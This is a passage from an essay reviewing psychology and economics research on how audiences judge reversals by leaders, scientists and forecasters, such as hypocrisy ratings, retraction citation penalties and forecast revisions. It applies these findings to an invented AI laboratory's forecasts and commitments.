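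Most explanations did little good. Leaders who appealed to the same moral value before and after, as in the death-penalty statement, still looked hypocritical, and those who dropped a moral position for pragmatic reasons did worse. It helped a little to cite a personally transformative experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, or to blame outside circumstances. The researchers' abstract, quoted in Neuroscience News' *Mind Changing Can Be Risky*, reports some evidence that these two justifications made leaders look more courageous but no less hypocritical. According to Adams, blaming outside circumstances helped less than citing personal experience.

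### Whether the vignettes leave out too much

In an October 2023 article, Fritz says he thinks these results exaggerate the danger to a sincere leader. Participants read a few lines about a leader they did not know. They could not watch the leader speak, and they did not know what the leader stood to gain or whether the leader had changed position on other issues.

The study materials partly support him. Kreps and her colleagues did supply an explanation, and some of their studies included a photograph or an interval of up to two years between the statements. But voters know much more about a real politician than they could learn from a short statement and a stock photograph.

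More detail might not have helped the moral leaders. Participants got equally little detail about leaders with moral and pragmatic stances, so the lack of detail alone cannot explain why they judged the moral leaders more harshly. To narrow that gap, fuller information would have to reassure people more about the moral leaders than about the pragmatic ones, and it could easily do the reverse. Fritz himself expects that participants would become more cynical if they learned what a leader stood to gain. He also discusses Joe Biden, whose campaign said in the first week of June 2019 that he supported the Hyde Amendment, a ban on federal funding for nearly all abortions. Biden announced later that week that he opposed it, while competing for the Democratic presidential nomination. Voters could look at decades of his record, and he gave his reasons in public, yet few believed that the change was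 sincere.

Fritz makes a stronger point about the word "hypocritical", suggesting that researchers ask participants why they chose it and discount the judgement if they mention only the inconsistency. A participant may give a high hypocrisy rating and mean only that the leader said two different things. If many participants meant this, the smaller effects on rated effectiveness and support are a better guide to what the leader lost. Other research suggests that a change of stated opinion is a fairly mild case of hypocrisy. Vaughan-Johnston (2023) cites work by Laurent and Clark, who found that people saw only modest hypocrisy when two attitudes conflicted and much more when an attitude conflicted with behaviour.

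Another weakness of the death-penalty statement is that the leader had learned nothing new. The risk of convicting innocent people was already known when the leader first spoke, and the leader had only thought harder about it. A participant could reasonably conclude that the first opinion was careless. Fritz gives an example that would make a better test, in which someone supports capital punishment only because it deters crime and then discovers that it does not. That person changes position because of new evidence, without any change in values. If participants condemned such a leader as strongly as the one in the vignette, they would be penalising updating itself.

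### Entrepreneurs who accepted a correction

*The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence* (John, Jeong and colleagues, 2019) reported that audiences can prefer people who back down. The first study examined a competition in which 84 entrepreneurs pitched their businesses to venture capitalists. After each pitch, the investors had two minutes for questions and sometimes presented facts that contradicted the entrepreneur's claims. Coders who did not know the purpose of the study read the transcripts and decided who had backed down. The 20 entrepreneurs who had were more likely than the others to be among the 22 finalists.

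The paper describes entrepreneurs who backed down as 5.87 times more likely to advance, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The published totals fit only one split, in which 11 of the 20 who backed down advanced and 11 of the 64 others did. That is 55 per cent against 17, or about three times as likely. With so few people, the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 18. The 64 may also include entrepreneurs who had nothing to concede because nobody confronted them with a contrary fact. If investors put their hardest questions to the businesses that interested them most, entrepreneurs who conceded would advance more often even if conceding impressed nobody.

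An experiment with 311 online participants removed that difficulty. They imagined being investors and read that a moderator, the founder of more than ten successful businesses, had found a mistake in an entrepreneur's plan. The plan left out labour costs, which lowered the projected profits by 5 per cent when included. Half the participants read that the entrepreneur corrected the figures, and half that he insisted on the original ones. The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 7.

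| Participants' rating | Corrected the figures | Insisted on them |
|---|---|---|
| Should advance | 4.95 | 3.45 |
| Intelligent | 5.13 | 3.97 |
| Confident | 4.50 | 5.65 |

The entrepreneur who changed position seemed less confident but more intelligent, and perceived intelligence had more influence on participants' decisions about who should advance. In another experiment, preferences depended on the job. The 186 participants read about two debaters who both faced factual evidence against their positions, one of whom changed his mind. Of the participants, 73 per cent preferred him as an engineer, but only 49 per cent preferred him as a motivational speaker.

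The preference also depended on the question being one of fact. When John and colleagues used a matter of opinion, observers thought the person who held firm was more intelligent. Robert Cialdini and colleagues had found the same in 1974, when participants watched one person try to persuade another on a question of taste. A forecaster may therefore get no credit for conceding to an argument that the audience regards as mere opinion.

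One of the four authors is Francesca Gino, which raises a question about the data behind these results. On the blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) presented evidence of tampering in four other papers she co-authored, all since retracted. They wrote that they believed many more of her papers, perhaps dozens, contained fake data, and that as far as they knew no co-author had helped to collect the data for the studies they had examined. Gino sued them and Harvard University, her employer.

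Readers of any other Gino paper therefore need to know who collected and handled its data. The Harvard Crimson (2023) reported that six researchers had asked 143 of Gino's co-authors who had done so for 138 papers. Their website, Many Co-Authors, publishes the replies without vetting them, so even a reassuring entry rests only on what a co-author reported.

The findings on the four retracted papers do not show whether the data behind this one are sound. John and colleagues posted their data, and their figures for the pitch competition are consistent with one another. The split of 11 and 11 reproduces both the odds ratio and its margin of error. This check can catch a reporting mistake, but altered data would pass it too. Until someone repeats the experiments with data that Gino had no part in collecting, their results are best treated as plausible but unconfirmed, and no conclusion about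 audiences should depend on them alone.

### Surprise at a broken certainty

Jacob Teeny, Jaroth Lanzalotta and Richard Petty doubted that morality itself explained the reactions Kreps and her colleagues had found. They suspected that audiences were reacting to surprise, because people who take a moral stance seem unlikely to change it. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprising Role of … Surprise … in Hypocrisy* (2023) describes how they tested this.

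Their participants first read about Cody, who opposed the death penalty either because executing prisoners is wrong or because it costs too much, but then voted to allow it. Participants thought he was more hypocritical when his objection had been moral, much as in the earlier studies. They had also expected the moral objection to be harder to change, and his vote surprised them more. To remove morality from the story, the researchers then described a man who was either a devoted or a lukewarm advocate of chocolate ice cream and who served vanilla at a party. The devoted advocate surprised participants more and seemed more hypocritical to them.

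Teeny's team also found ways to reduce the effect. Participants judged a member of an invented historical culture less harshly for a contradiction when they were told that people in that culture often revised their moral beliefs. In the last experiment, a man opposed capital punishment and then voted for it. Participants found him less hypocritical if they learned that before the vote he had happened to attend an event where speakers made the moral case for capital punishment. Kreps's team had found that a transformative experience did not change hypocrisy ratings. The two results are hard to reconcile, though Teeny's participants judged a vote that contradicted a stated view, while Kreps's judged a new statement.

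If Teeny's team is right, moral language is one of several ways for a speaker to sound unlikely to change. A laboratory that calls its testing rule ironclad would be judged more harshly for dropping it, even if it never mentioned ethics. People would expect revisions from a laboratory that publishes a 30 per cent forecast. Based on the experiments, *Which of the following two people is more of a hypocrite?*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, recommends that people explain how they came across compelling arguments, or present themselves as open to rational argument.

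That is good advice for forecasts, but a laboratory's promises are worth less if it says it often reconsiders them. A reversal that surprises nobody can also still be harmful. Teeny warns against excusing a politician who flip-flops so often that nobody is surprised any more.

### Backing down from a public threat

Other experiments test threats, which are more like commitments because a leader who makes a threat is saying what he or she will do. Fritz summarises a survey experiment by Michael Tomz (2007) with more than 1,000 US residents, who disapproved of a leader who made an international threat and did not carry it out. They thought this wavering hurt the country's reputation and credibility. Their disapproval is the audience cost that Fearon's model assumes.

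Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) found that a fictional president who backed down lost significantly less approval when the president told the public that new information had made this the right course for the nation. Joshua Robison (2017) likewise found that an explanation often led audiences to judge a change of position less harshly.

These explanations worked better than the ones Kreps's moral leaders gave, and Fritz suggests two reasons. The first is that backing down from a threat may not be a clearly moral issue. The second, which he finds more plausible, is that Levendusky and Horowitz made it clear to participants that the president had decided correctly. John and colleagues similarly told participants that the business plan contained an error, whereas nobody told Kreps's participants which side of the death-penalty debate was right.

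This difference matters in real disputes, because no experimenter vouches for the new position and a president who has lost his nerve can also claim to have new information.

### From individual leaders to organisations

Across these experiments, audiences judged a reversal more harshly when the original statement used moral language or expressed certainty, and less harshly when they accepted new evidence for the change as sound. The evidence for the harsher judgments is stronger, because two separate teams found a difference between moral and practical stances. Audiences may also judge a reversal less harshly as time passes. David Doherty, Conor Dowling and Michael Miller (2016) found that participants doubted a fictional state representative's character more when his change of position on a policy such as abortion was recent. Fritz also cites research in which leaders who seemed competent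 lost less approval for being inconsistent.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to an AI company whose critics are researchers. Doherty and his colleagues found that people judged a change more harshly when they felt confident in their ability to assess the issue. Experts have more of that confidence than the public, and they may be quicker to think that an organisation should have known better. But they can also tell whether new evidence justified the change, which most participants in these experiments could not do. The vignettes do not show whether experts would be harsher or fairer than the participants were.

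The vignettes resemble companies' written announcements in that neither shows body language. Fritz advises leaders not to announce a change of mind in a written statement, because followers want to see and hear them, but companies usually announce changes that way. Unlike the participants, however, readers of a company's blog post have years of earlier posts and some idea of who gains from the change.

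Participants also lost nothing from the reversals they read about, and most of the leaders had stated opinions rather than made commitments. The results are therefore weak evidence of how people react when an organisation breaks a promise they relied on.

Employees are among the people most likely to have relied on a company's promises, and they may find it hard to ask about a change they suspect. Fritz cites research on a values-driven organisation by Sandra Cha and Amy Edmondson (2006), who argue that followers rarely check their suspicions of hypocrisy because leaders have power over them. Unchecked suspicions can permanently damage a leader's image, even if there was an innocent explanation.

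Outsiders may not notice a reversal. The Psychonomic Society describes three studies by Putnam and colleagues in which people followed candidates through two debates and then tried to recall each candidate's latest position. Participants did worse when a candidate had changed position, largely because they gave the old position as the current one. In most of the other experiments, the researchers made sure participants knew of the change. An organisation may therefore escape much of the penalty from an inattentive public but still face all of it from specialists who keep copies of its old policies.

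The best evidence on organisations comes from elections. Margit Tavits (2007) examined forty years of data from 23 democracies and concluded that voters did not mind when parties shifted on pragmatic issues, mainly economic ones, but judged shifts on matters of principle more harshly. Real votes are better evidence than ratings of an imaginary congressman, but parties choose when to shift, and a party already in trouble may be more inclined to do so. Tavits admits that some issues, such as foreign policy, are both pragmatic and principled. A laboratory's safety policy is also both, since its writers may regard a testing threshold as an engineering estimate while its readers take it as a statement of what the laboratory will not do to other people.

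Speakers may misjudge how harshly audiences will judge them. Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues (2025) compared the reactions American partisans expected for departing from their party's view with how fellow partisans reacted, and found that people overestimated the backlash. This matters because people deciding whether to admit a change of mind can base that decision only on the reaction they expect.

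## Experiments on people who expect to be judged

Criticism could stop people from changing their minds, or only from admitting that they have. Psychologists have studied both, mostly in separate experiments. Recent research on American partisans measures what people are willing to say, while older research measures how people think when they are accountable, meaning they expect to justify their judgements to somebody.

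### The backlash that dissenters expect

Spelman and colleagues ran ten studies with 4,535 Democrats and Republicans. In the basic design, "predictors" estimated how another member of their party would treat them if they moved away from the party's usual view on an issue such as abortion. "Reactors" said how they would treat a party member who had done so. Both groups rated exclusion, disrespect, criticism and similar treatment on a scale from 1 to 7.

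In the first study, with 500 participants, predictors expected an average score of 3.95 and reactors gave 2.59. Across the research, the gap averaged 0.87 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen predictor would give a higher score than a randomly chosen reactor about 73% of the time.

Reactors may simply have wanted to look tolerant, so the second study put money at stake. The researchers paired 278 people with members of their own party. Each pair chatted for five minutes and expected to work together for a small bonus. The researchers then told the reactor in each pair that the predictor's support for the party line had fallen by one point on a seven-point scale. Of the 139 predictors, 26 expected the reactor to ask for a different partner, but only 11 reactors did. Predictors thought the reactor would keep 5.7 cents of a ten-cent bonus, and reactors chose to keep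 5.2.

The gap was 0.36 standard deviations when measured in money and 1.12 when measured by ratings in the same study. People seem to expect too much backlash, but the average gap of 0.87 comes from ratings and may overstate the error. The money measure could instead understate it if ten cents is too little to bring out a real grudge.

Misjudging how strongly other people held their views does not fully explain the predictors' error. The supplement to *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change* describes an experiment with 401 participants in which researchers told predictors whether their partner's support for the party line was moderate or extreme. They still expected a score of 4.12, when the true average was 2.47.

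Dissent did lower reactors' ratings. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated a person who had switched sides on a partisan issue at −0.25, compared with +0.48 when the switch concerned a harmless question, such as whether official weather alerts should include emojis. Predictors had expected a rating of −1.05 for the partisan switch.

### What causes the fear, and whether it causes silence

After the researchers asked people to write in favour of the other party's view, 147 of them really did agree less with their own party. They too overestimated the backlash. Two months later 93 of them returned, and the researchers reminded a random subset of what had happened. Those who got the reminder expected a score of 3.40, and the rest expected 2.31.

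People reminded of the change therefore expected a larger penalty, although those without the reminder had little reason to expect any rejection. This study also departed from its registered plan more than the others did. According to the supplement, the researchers pooled three samples and dropped a planned comparison after seeing the results, because they had decided it was flawed.

A study with 596 participants gives cleaner evidence about party conflict. Each participant considered either online gambling or the government's use of AI for surveillance. The researchers told some participants that the parties were deeply split on the issue and told others that the parties were not. Hearing of a split raised the score that predictors expected from 3.13 to 4.42 and the score that reactors gave from 2.10 to 2.74. Predictors were right that people judge a change of mind more harshly on a partisan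 issue, but they expected about twice the increase that occurred.

The evidence that people stay silent because they expect to be judged is weaker. Among 131 partisans who had changed their minds in the past year, those who expected harsher treatment were more likely to report censoring themselves. The correlation was 0.22, so one answer accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The expectation may not cause the silence, since a generally anxious person might both expect harsh treatment and say little.

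In another study, researchers randomly assigned predictors to a partisan issue, abortion, or a harmless one, postal deliveries. Those assigned to abortion said they would be more likely to hide a change of mind (4.68 against 3.75 out of 7). Because the assignment was random, we can conclude that the issue caused the difference. Spelman and colleagues attribute it to expected rejection, based on a statistical analysis, but abortion differs from postal deliveries in many other ways that could also explain it.

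The last study manipulated the fear itself. Its 620 participants had all changed their minds on a partisan issue in real life. Before predicting the score that reactors would give, some listed three things they had done for their party and others listed three things they had done against it. The first group predicted 3.33 and the second 3.87, while reactors gave 2.36. The exercise caused the difference between the two groups, and the predictions of people who recalled their loyalty were closer to the actual score.

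Kellogg Insight's *Bucking the Party Line May Not Be as Perilous as People Think* (2026) recommends the loyalty exercise as a practical tool. This goes further than the evidence allows, because every predictor listed either loyal or disloyal acts, leaving no predictors without an exercise for comparison. When asked how loyal they felt, those who listed loyal acts averaged 5.70 and those who listed disloyal acts averaged 4.91. Reactors, who did no exercise, averaged 5.45. Listing disloyal acts may therefore have raised expectations of rejection more than listing loyal acts lowered them. The researchers also didn't measure whether people with more accurate expectations became more willing to speak.

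Spelman and colleagues suspect that when dissenters in a party keep quiet, the party looks more uniform, which makes other dissenters more afraid to speak. This is plausible, and it could happen just as easily in a research community. But everyone who made a prediction in these studies had already changed a view or was imagining having done so. The results therefore cannot show whether fear of criticism stops people from changing their minds.

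### Thinking before and after taking a stand

An older experiment addresses that question more directly. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four disputes, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue and marked their opinions on a scale, some in that order and others in reverse.

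The researchers also varied the audience. They told one group that all its answers would be anonymous. They told the others that they would have to explain their opinions to another participant, whom they described as liberal to some, as conservative to others, and not at all to the rest.

Coders then scored the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that executions are barbaric would score 1. Someone torn between punishing terrible crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person would score 3.

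| Expected audience | Thoughts written before giving an opinion | Thoughts written after giving an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to defend their views made people consider more sides of a question when they had not yet stated an opinion and did not know what their audience wanted to hear. Once they had stated one, expecting to defend it made their thinking more one-sided. Stating an opinion anonymously made almost no difference, so the one-sided thinking came from the combination of stating an opinion and having an audience.

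The written thoughts also help to distinguish what participants believed from what they were willing to say, because the researchers promised to keep the thoughts confidential, while the partner would see the opinions. Participants who wrote their thoughts first shifted their stated opinions towards those of a partner whose views they knew. On a scale where 7 is the most liberal, they averaged 5.49 with a liberal partner, 4.37 with a conservative partner and 4.80 with no partner.

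Participants' confidential thoughts shifted in the same direction as their stated opinions. They listed an average of 0.49 conservative thoughts when they expected a liberal audience and 0.78 when they expected no audience. Adjusting for these thoughts reduced the shift in opinions but did not remove it. The expected audience appears to have changed what people thought, and also to have moved their stated opinions a little further than the change in their thoughts explains.

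The change may not have lasted. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people shift towards their audience's view and return to their own once the audience has gone. The 1989 experiment did not test for this. It measured how participants thought about familiar disputes such as capital punishment, and seeing both sides of a dispute does not necessarily bring someone nearer the truth. Because participants received no new evidence, the experiment did not measure how well they updated their beliefs.

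Falk and Zimmermann, whose participants in Bonn brought two estimates closer together when a job depended on it, have also studied how people respond to new evidence. In their work on early commitment, people who had already stated an estimate made less use of later information than people who had not. The tasks had right answers and no political content, so party loyalty cannot explain the result. However, some people may have believed the new information more than their second answers showed.

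### Audiences that make people more careful

Accountability can also help people update. Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who expected to justify their views were less overconfident and more willing to revise a first impression when evidence contradicted it. A summary published by the National Academies lists further studies in which accountability improved probability estimates or made people take evidence against their hypothesis more seriously. It also lists studies in which accountability made people more defensive, more easily distracted by uninformative details, or more likely to accept plausible but bad arguments.

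Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this literature in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must also be well informed, interested in accuracy and in how people reached their judgement, and entitled to ask about it.

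When a newspaper attacks Tarn, the invented laboratory, for moving its forecast, few of these conditions are met. The directors have already published a date, they know what the newspaper thinks, and the newspaper may not care how they worked the date out. A reviewer who asks to see their reasoning before they choose the next date would meet most of the conditions.

Scrutiny of that kind does not have to feel like an attack. In the 1989 experiment, participants who expected to explain themselves were more nervous than the others (4.30 against 3.11 out of 7) but also had more fun (3.93 against 3.15).

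Professionals often know their audience, however, and may give it what it wants. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting about advertising copy with staff from several agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Similarly, according to research that Tetlock and colleagues cite, negotiators find it harder to compromise when they must justify a deal to the people they represent, probably because they want to look strong.

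### Spending more on a failing choice

People sometimes stick with a strategy after it has gone wrong. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students played a manager dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division to favour first, and others inherited that choice. They then learned how the chosen division had done and allocated a second sum. If it had done badly, the students who had chosen it gave it more than those who had inherited the choice, but if it had done well, the two groups gave it similar amounts.

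Both groups saw the same results, so any need the struggling division had for more money cannot explain the gap. Staw concluded that people were trying to justify their first decision. Psychologists call this "escalation of commitment", where "commitment" means attachment to a course of action, not a promise.

Later attempts to replicate the result have been less successful. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an open-science group's atlas of replications, lists one mixed result and one failure. In the failed replication, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), Białek and colleagues report that their 365 participants invested more in the more promising projects. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for the effect. Responsibility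 for a bad decision probably makes some people stick to it in some circumstances, but the effect is not reliable.

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* found a strong bias towards continuing with failing new products, even among senior executives. Better information and stopping rules that the executives set for themselves at the launch did little to reduce the bias. Rules imposed from outside worked better, as did giving the decision to someone new.

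Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) tested similar advice in a working organisation. They found conditional support for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones, but no support for the idea that lowering the risk of failure reduces escalation.

Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. Of the experiments here, this one is closest to the situation of an organisation under attack for its strategy. It suggests that threatening people's jobs while demanding that they defend their record can make them commit further to a failing policy. Given how Staw's original finding has fared, though, a single related experiment is modest evidence.

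### Judging how people decided

In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways of getting people out of losing projects. Three worked best: making bad results less threatening, setting minimum targets in advance that would trigger a change of policy if missed, and evaluating people on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out. Holding people accountable for the outcome tended to increase their commitment to the losing project.

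Suppose that a research programme at Tarn is failing and the board will judge its manager by results. Closing the programme makes the failure certain, while another year of funding leaves some chance of rescue, and Tarn, not the manager, pays for that year. If the board instead judges how the manager weighed the evidence, closing the programme promptly can count as good work.

The experimental support is weaker than the logic would lead one to expect. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and marks it as failed. They followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could but did not find the original effects, so they ran a second experiment with stronger accountability. *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse* (Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt, 2023) reports two experiments on a related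 bias, people's tendency to avoid losses even when doing so is irrational, and found that neither accountability for process nor accountability for outcomes affected it.

Even where judging the process helps, it may help only with some problems. In three studies reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011), participants made estimates from several cues. Holding them accountable for their process improved their judgement when each cue contributed separately, but not when the cues interacted. Forecasting when regulators will approve a medicine could well involve interacting cues, because a good trial result does little to bring approval closer if the factory fails its inspection.

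People held accountable for how they make decisions may also respond too strongly to near misses. In an experiment by Tetlock and Keith Markman, they invested less in options that had nearly failed, and more in options that had nearly succeeded, than people accountable only for results did. A near miss does contain some information, so this is not clearly a mistake. But a board that demands a documented reason for every decision could lead its managers to draw too many lessons from chance events.

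*Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter written for managers, treats the choice between judging people on how they decide and judging them on their results as a recurring dilemma. It notes blind spots in the experiments that favour judging the process. It is still sensible to ask how an organisation reached a view, because the answer helps outsiders judge that view, but asking may not make the organisation better at updating its beliefs.

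### From participants to organisations

Organisations that have published a forecast or a strategy mostly face the conditions that these experiments found unfavourable to rethinking. Tarn's directors have taken a stand, they know what their funders and critics want to hear, and some of them may lose their jobs if the date proves badly wrong. Harsh criticism at that point is likely to make them look for defences. They are more likely to think again if people whose opinions they cannot guess question them before the next forecast.

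Unlike an individual, Tarn can also give the review to someone who had no part in the old forecast. The experiments with executives and the test in a working organisation both lend some support to this. Changing the reviewer won't remove all the pressure, because the new reviewer still works for Tarn and journalists will report the reversal under Tarn's name.

The partisan studies probably apply less well to Tarn. Their participants judged strangers or people they had just met, one at a time, and Spelman and colleagues say that closer relationships and larger groups need separate study. In the paired study, eight per cent of partners asked for someone else. If Tarn lost the same share of fifty funders, it would lose four, and one of those might supply half its budget. A rival could also use the reversal to win over customers, which nobody in these studies had a reason to do. Tarn's directors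 may fear a backlash as much as the partisans did, but their fear may be more accurate.

Almost all of this research treats sticking to a position as a possible error, which suits forecasts and strategies better than commitments. If Tarn's directors publicly promise four weeks of outside testing and then think mainly of reasons to keep the promise, their one-sided thinking may protect the people who relied on it, even though the same kind of thinking makes their forecasts worse.

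None of these experiments tested how people handle new evidence after being criticised for a reversal. To test this directly, researchers could recruit forecasters who had just revised an estimate, criticise a random half of them for it, and give everyone new information. They would then ask each forecaster for one forecast for publication and another in confidence, with a payment for accuracy. If the criticism had only taught people to hide their views, the two groups would differ only in their published forecasts.

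## What happened to scientists and forecasters who revised

Scientists who take back a published result and forecasters who revise a probability on the record risk more than participants in an experiment, who risk little by changing their minds. Scientists' citations and forecasters' scores show what happened to them over years, but not always why, because they weren't randomly assigned to change position.

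### Citations after a retraction

When a journal retracts a paper, it tells readers not to rely on the findings. The author's earlier papers still stand, and citations to them roughly measure how much other scientists still trust the author. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) applied this measure to retractions across all fields in the Web of Science, a database of published research.

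Their main analysis covers 667 retracted papers and 1,737 authors who each had only one retraction. These authors had written 45,039 earlier papers, or about 26 each. The researchers matched the earlier papers with others from the same field and year that had gathered citations at the same rate until the retraction, then measured how far the two groups' citation rates diverged afterwards.

| Citations lost per year, compared with matched papers | Authors reported the error | Authors did not report it |
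|---|---|---|
| Retracted paper, after five or more years | 86.2% | 81.5% |
| Authors' earlier papers, first two years | No significant loss | 4.7% |
| Authors' earlier papers, after five or more years | No significant loss | 12.5% |

The 12.5 per cent applies to each of an author's earlier papers, so the losses add up. The average retracted paper loses 2.88 citations a year. If the authors did not report the error, each author's earlier papers together lose another 2.36 a year on average, and 5.39 a year after five years. The losses extend to papers published up to a decade before the retraction.

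Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, compared faculty members who had a paper retracted with authors who had not. Citations to the first group's earlier work fell by 10 per cent on average. The researchers think readers inferred that the work had been mediocre all along, much as observers in the reputation models infer a lack of skill from a reversal. Eminent scientists lost more citations than lesser-known ones when the retraction was for fraud or misconduct, but not when it was for an honest mistake.

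### Whether owning up protects an author

Retractions that authors request probably involve mostly honest errors, such as a contaminated sample or a bug in the code, because someone who invented data has little reason to tell the journal. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that these errors may have been more innocuous or easier to explain. Their table is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that scientists can protect their reputations by reporting their own mistakes.

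That difference could produce the whole gap. Suppose readers cite an author's earlier work 15 per cent less after fraud and no less after an honest mistake, whoever reports it. If fraud caused 80 per cent of the retractions that authors did not report and none of those they did, citations would fall by an average of 12 per cent in the first group and not at all in the second. Those figures are close to the real long-run ones, even though readers in the example give authors no credit for reporting their own errors.

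Authors who report their own errors may also differ from those who don't. Careful researchers are more likely to find their own mistakes, and their colleagues may already have trusted them for other reasons. Matching papers by their citations does not remove this difference. Authors reported the error in only 22 per cent of retractions, so the estimate for this group is less precise and could have missed a small loss. A better study would compare authors who made the same kind of mistake, some of whom reported it before anyone else noticed.

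Readers may still be right to trust an author who comes forward. If people who commit fraud rarely confess, a confession is evidence of an honest mistake. But if confessing reliably protected people, a scientist who expected to be exposed for fraud could confess to a mistake first.

Even if owning up does protect an author's earlier work, the author may still lose fewer citations by staying silent. Suppose an author who cares only about citations finds an error, and the average losses apply. An author who reports the error loses 2.88 citations a year. One who stays silent loses nothing unless someone else finds the error, and then loses 5.24 a year (2.88 + 2.36). The author therefore does better by staying silent unless the chance of discovery is above 55 per cent. With the larger loss that appears after five years, the threshold falls to about 35 per cent. Critics could lower it further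 by giving credit for self-correction.

A retraction also reduces a paper's citations more than a failed replication does, where other researchers repeat a study and do not get its result. *Self-correction in science* (2022) found that retraction cut a paper's citations to less than half in the following years. It describes the effect of a failed replication as much weaker, if any. An author who says nothing after a failed replication can therefore expect to keep most of the paper's citations.

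### What scientists expect and what they respect

In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine a failed replication of either their own work or someone else's. The scientists expected a failure to harm their own reputation more than another researcher's, and to make other people think less of the rest of their work. Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the damage, as American partisans do when they expect a backlash for breaking with their party.

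But both sides of this comparison are hypothetical. Scientists lose nothing by being generous to a colleague in a survey, but they might be less forgiving when choosing whom to hire. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022) suggests that the fear may be well-founded. It cites a survey in which Americans rated an imaginary researcher after learning that someone had failed to replicate the researcher's result.

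Fetterman and Sassenberg also found that admitting the error after a failed replication hurt a scientist's reputation less than refusing to admit it. By that point the failure is public, so the scientist can only admit the error or refuse to. A scientist who has privately found a mistake can also keep quiet, and the survey does not compare admitting a mistake with staying silent.

*Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (Ebersole, Axt and Nosek, 2016) surveyed 4,786 American adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 researchers. Respondents cared more about how scientists pursued knowledge and responded to replications than about whether their first results were true. They also preferred a scientist with boring but certain results to one with exciting but uncertain results, but the researchers surveyed believed that the second scientist would receive more rewards.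 If they are right, a scientist can gain colleagues' respect by correcting a result and still lose a job to someone with a more exciting result.

*Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney et al., 2021) presents 13 statements from the Loss-of-Confidence Project, in which psychologists explained why they no longer trusted one of their own published findings. It also reports a survey of researchers in several disciplines, which suggests that such doubts are common but rarely become public.

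Fear of criticism is only one possible reason researchers don't publish their doubts. Journals can retract a result that is clearly wrong, but they have no routine way to report that a researcher's confidence has fallen from 90 per cent to 50. The researcher's co-authors may still believe the result, or the paper may be so little noticed that a correction seems pointless. Less harsh criticism would not remove these obstacles, but a regular place to publish such doubts might.

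### Forecasters who revise often

Forecasters can publish a change from 90 per cent to 50 per cent by entering a new number. The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of them for a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. They gave probabilities for world events, such as whether a president would leave office by a certain date, and could revise their forecasts at any time until the question closed.

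*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 of these forecasters, who worked alone and had revised their answers on at least ten questions. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is 2(1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.5.

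The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, including the first, and changed the probability by 20 percentage points at each revision. The researchers measured these habits on half of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the other half. The table shows the predicted scores for an untrained forecaster one standard deviation below or above the mean on each habit and average in other respects.

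| Habit | Below average | Brier score | Above average | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of a revision | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of forecasts that repeat the last one | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

The best forecasters revised often and in small steps. Small revisions were associated mainly with accurate first forecasts, which left less to correct. Frequent revisers started out no more accurate than others but became more accurate as a question went on.

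Atanasov and colleagues recalculated how accurate the final forecasts would have been if every forecaster had made larger or smaller revisions. The actual sizes were nearly ideal, and making them 20 to 30 per cent larger would have improved the final forecasts by only 0.3 per cent on average, so an organisation should not conclude that it ought to make smaller revisions. A large revision is some evidence that the earlier forecast was poor, but a forecaster who starts with a poor forecast still needs to make one.

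In an experiment within the tournament, about half of the forecasters, chosen at random, received an hour of training in how to use base rates, combine sources and respond to new information. Members of the research team wrote in Scientific American that the trained forecasters revised more often and in smaller steps, and were more accurate than the rest. The training caused these differences, but the smaller steps may not have caused the greater accuracy, since learning to use base rates also improves first forecasts.

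Forecasters in the tournament had little to gain from looking consistent. The organisers publicly recognised the most accurate with a leaderboard and an invitation for the top 2 per cent to join teams of "superforecasters". The results show how people revise when accuracy brings status, whereas a company's forecasters may also have to please customers and investors.

### Why revisions may come too slowly

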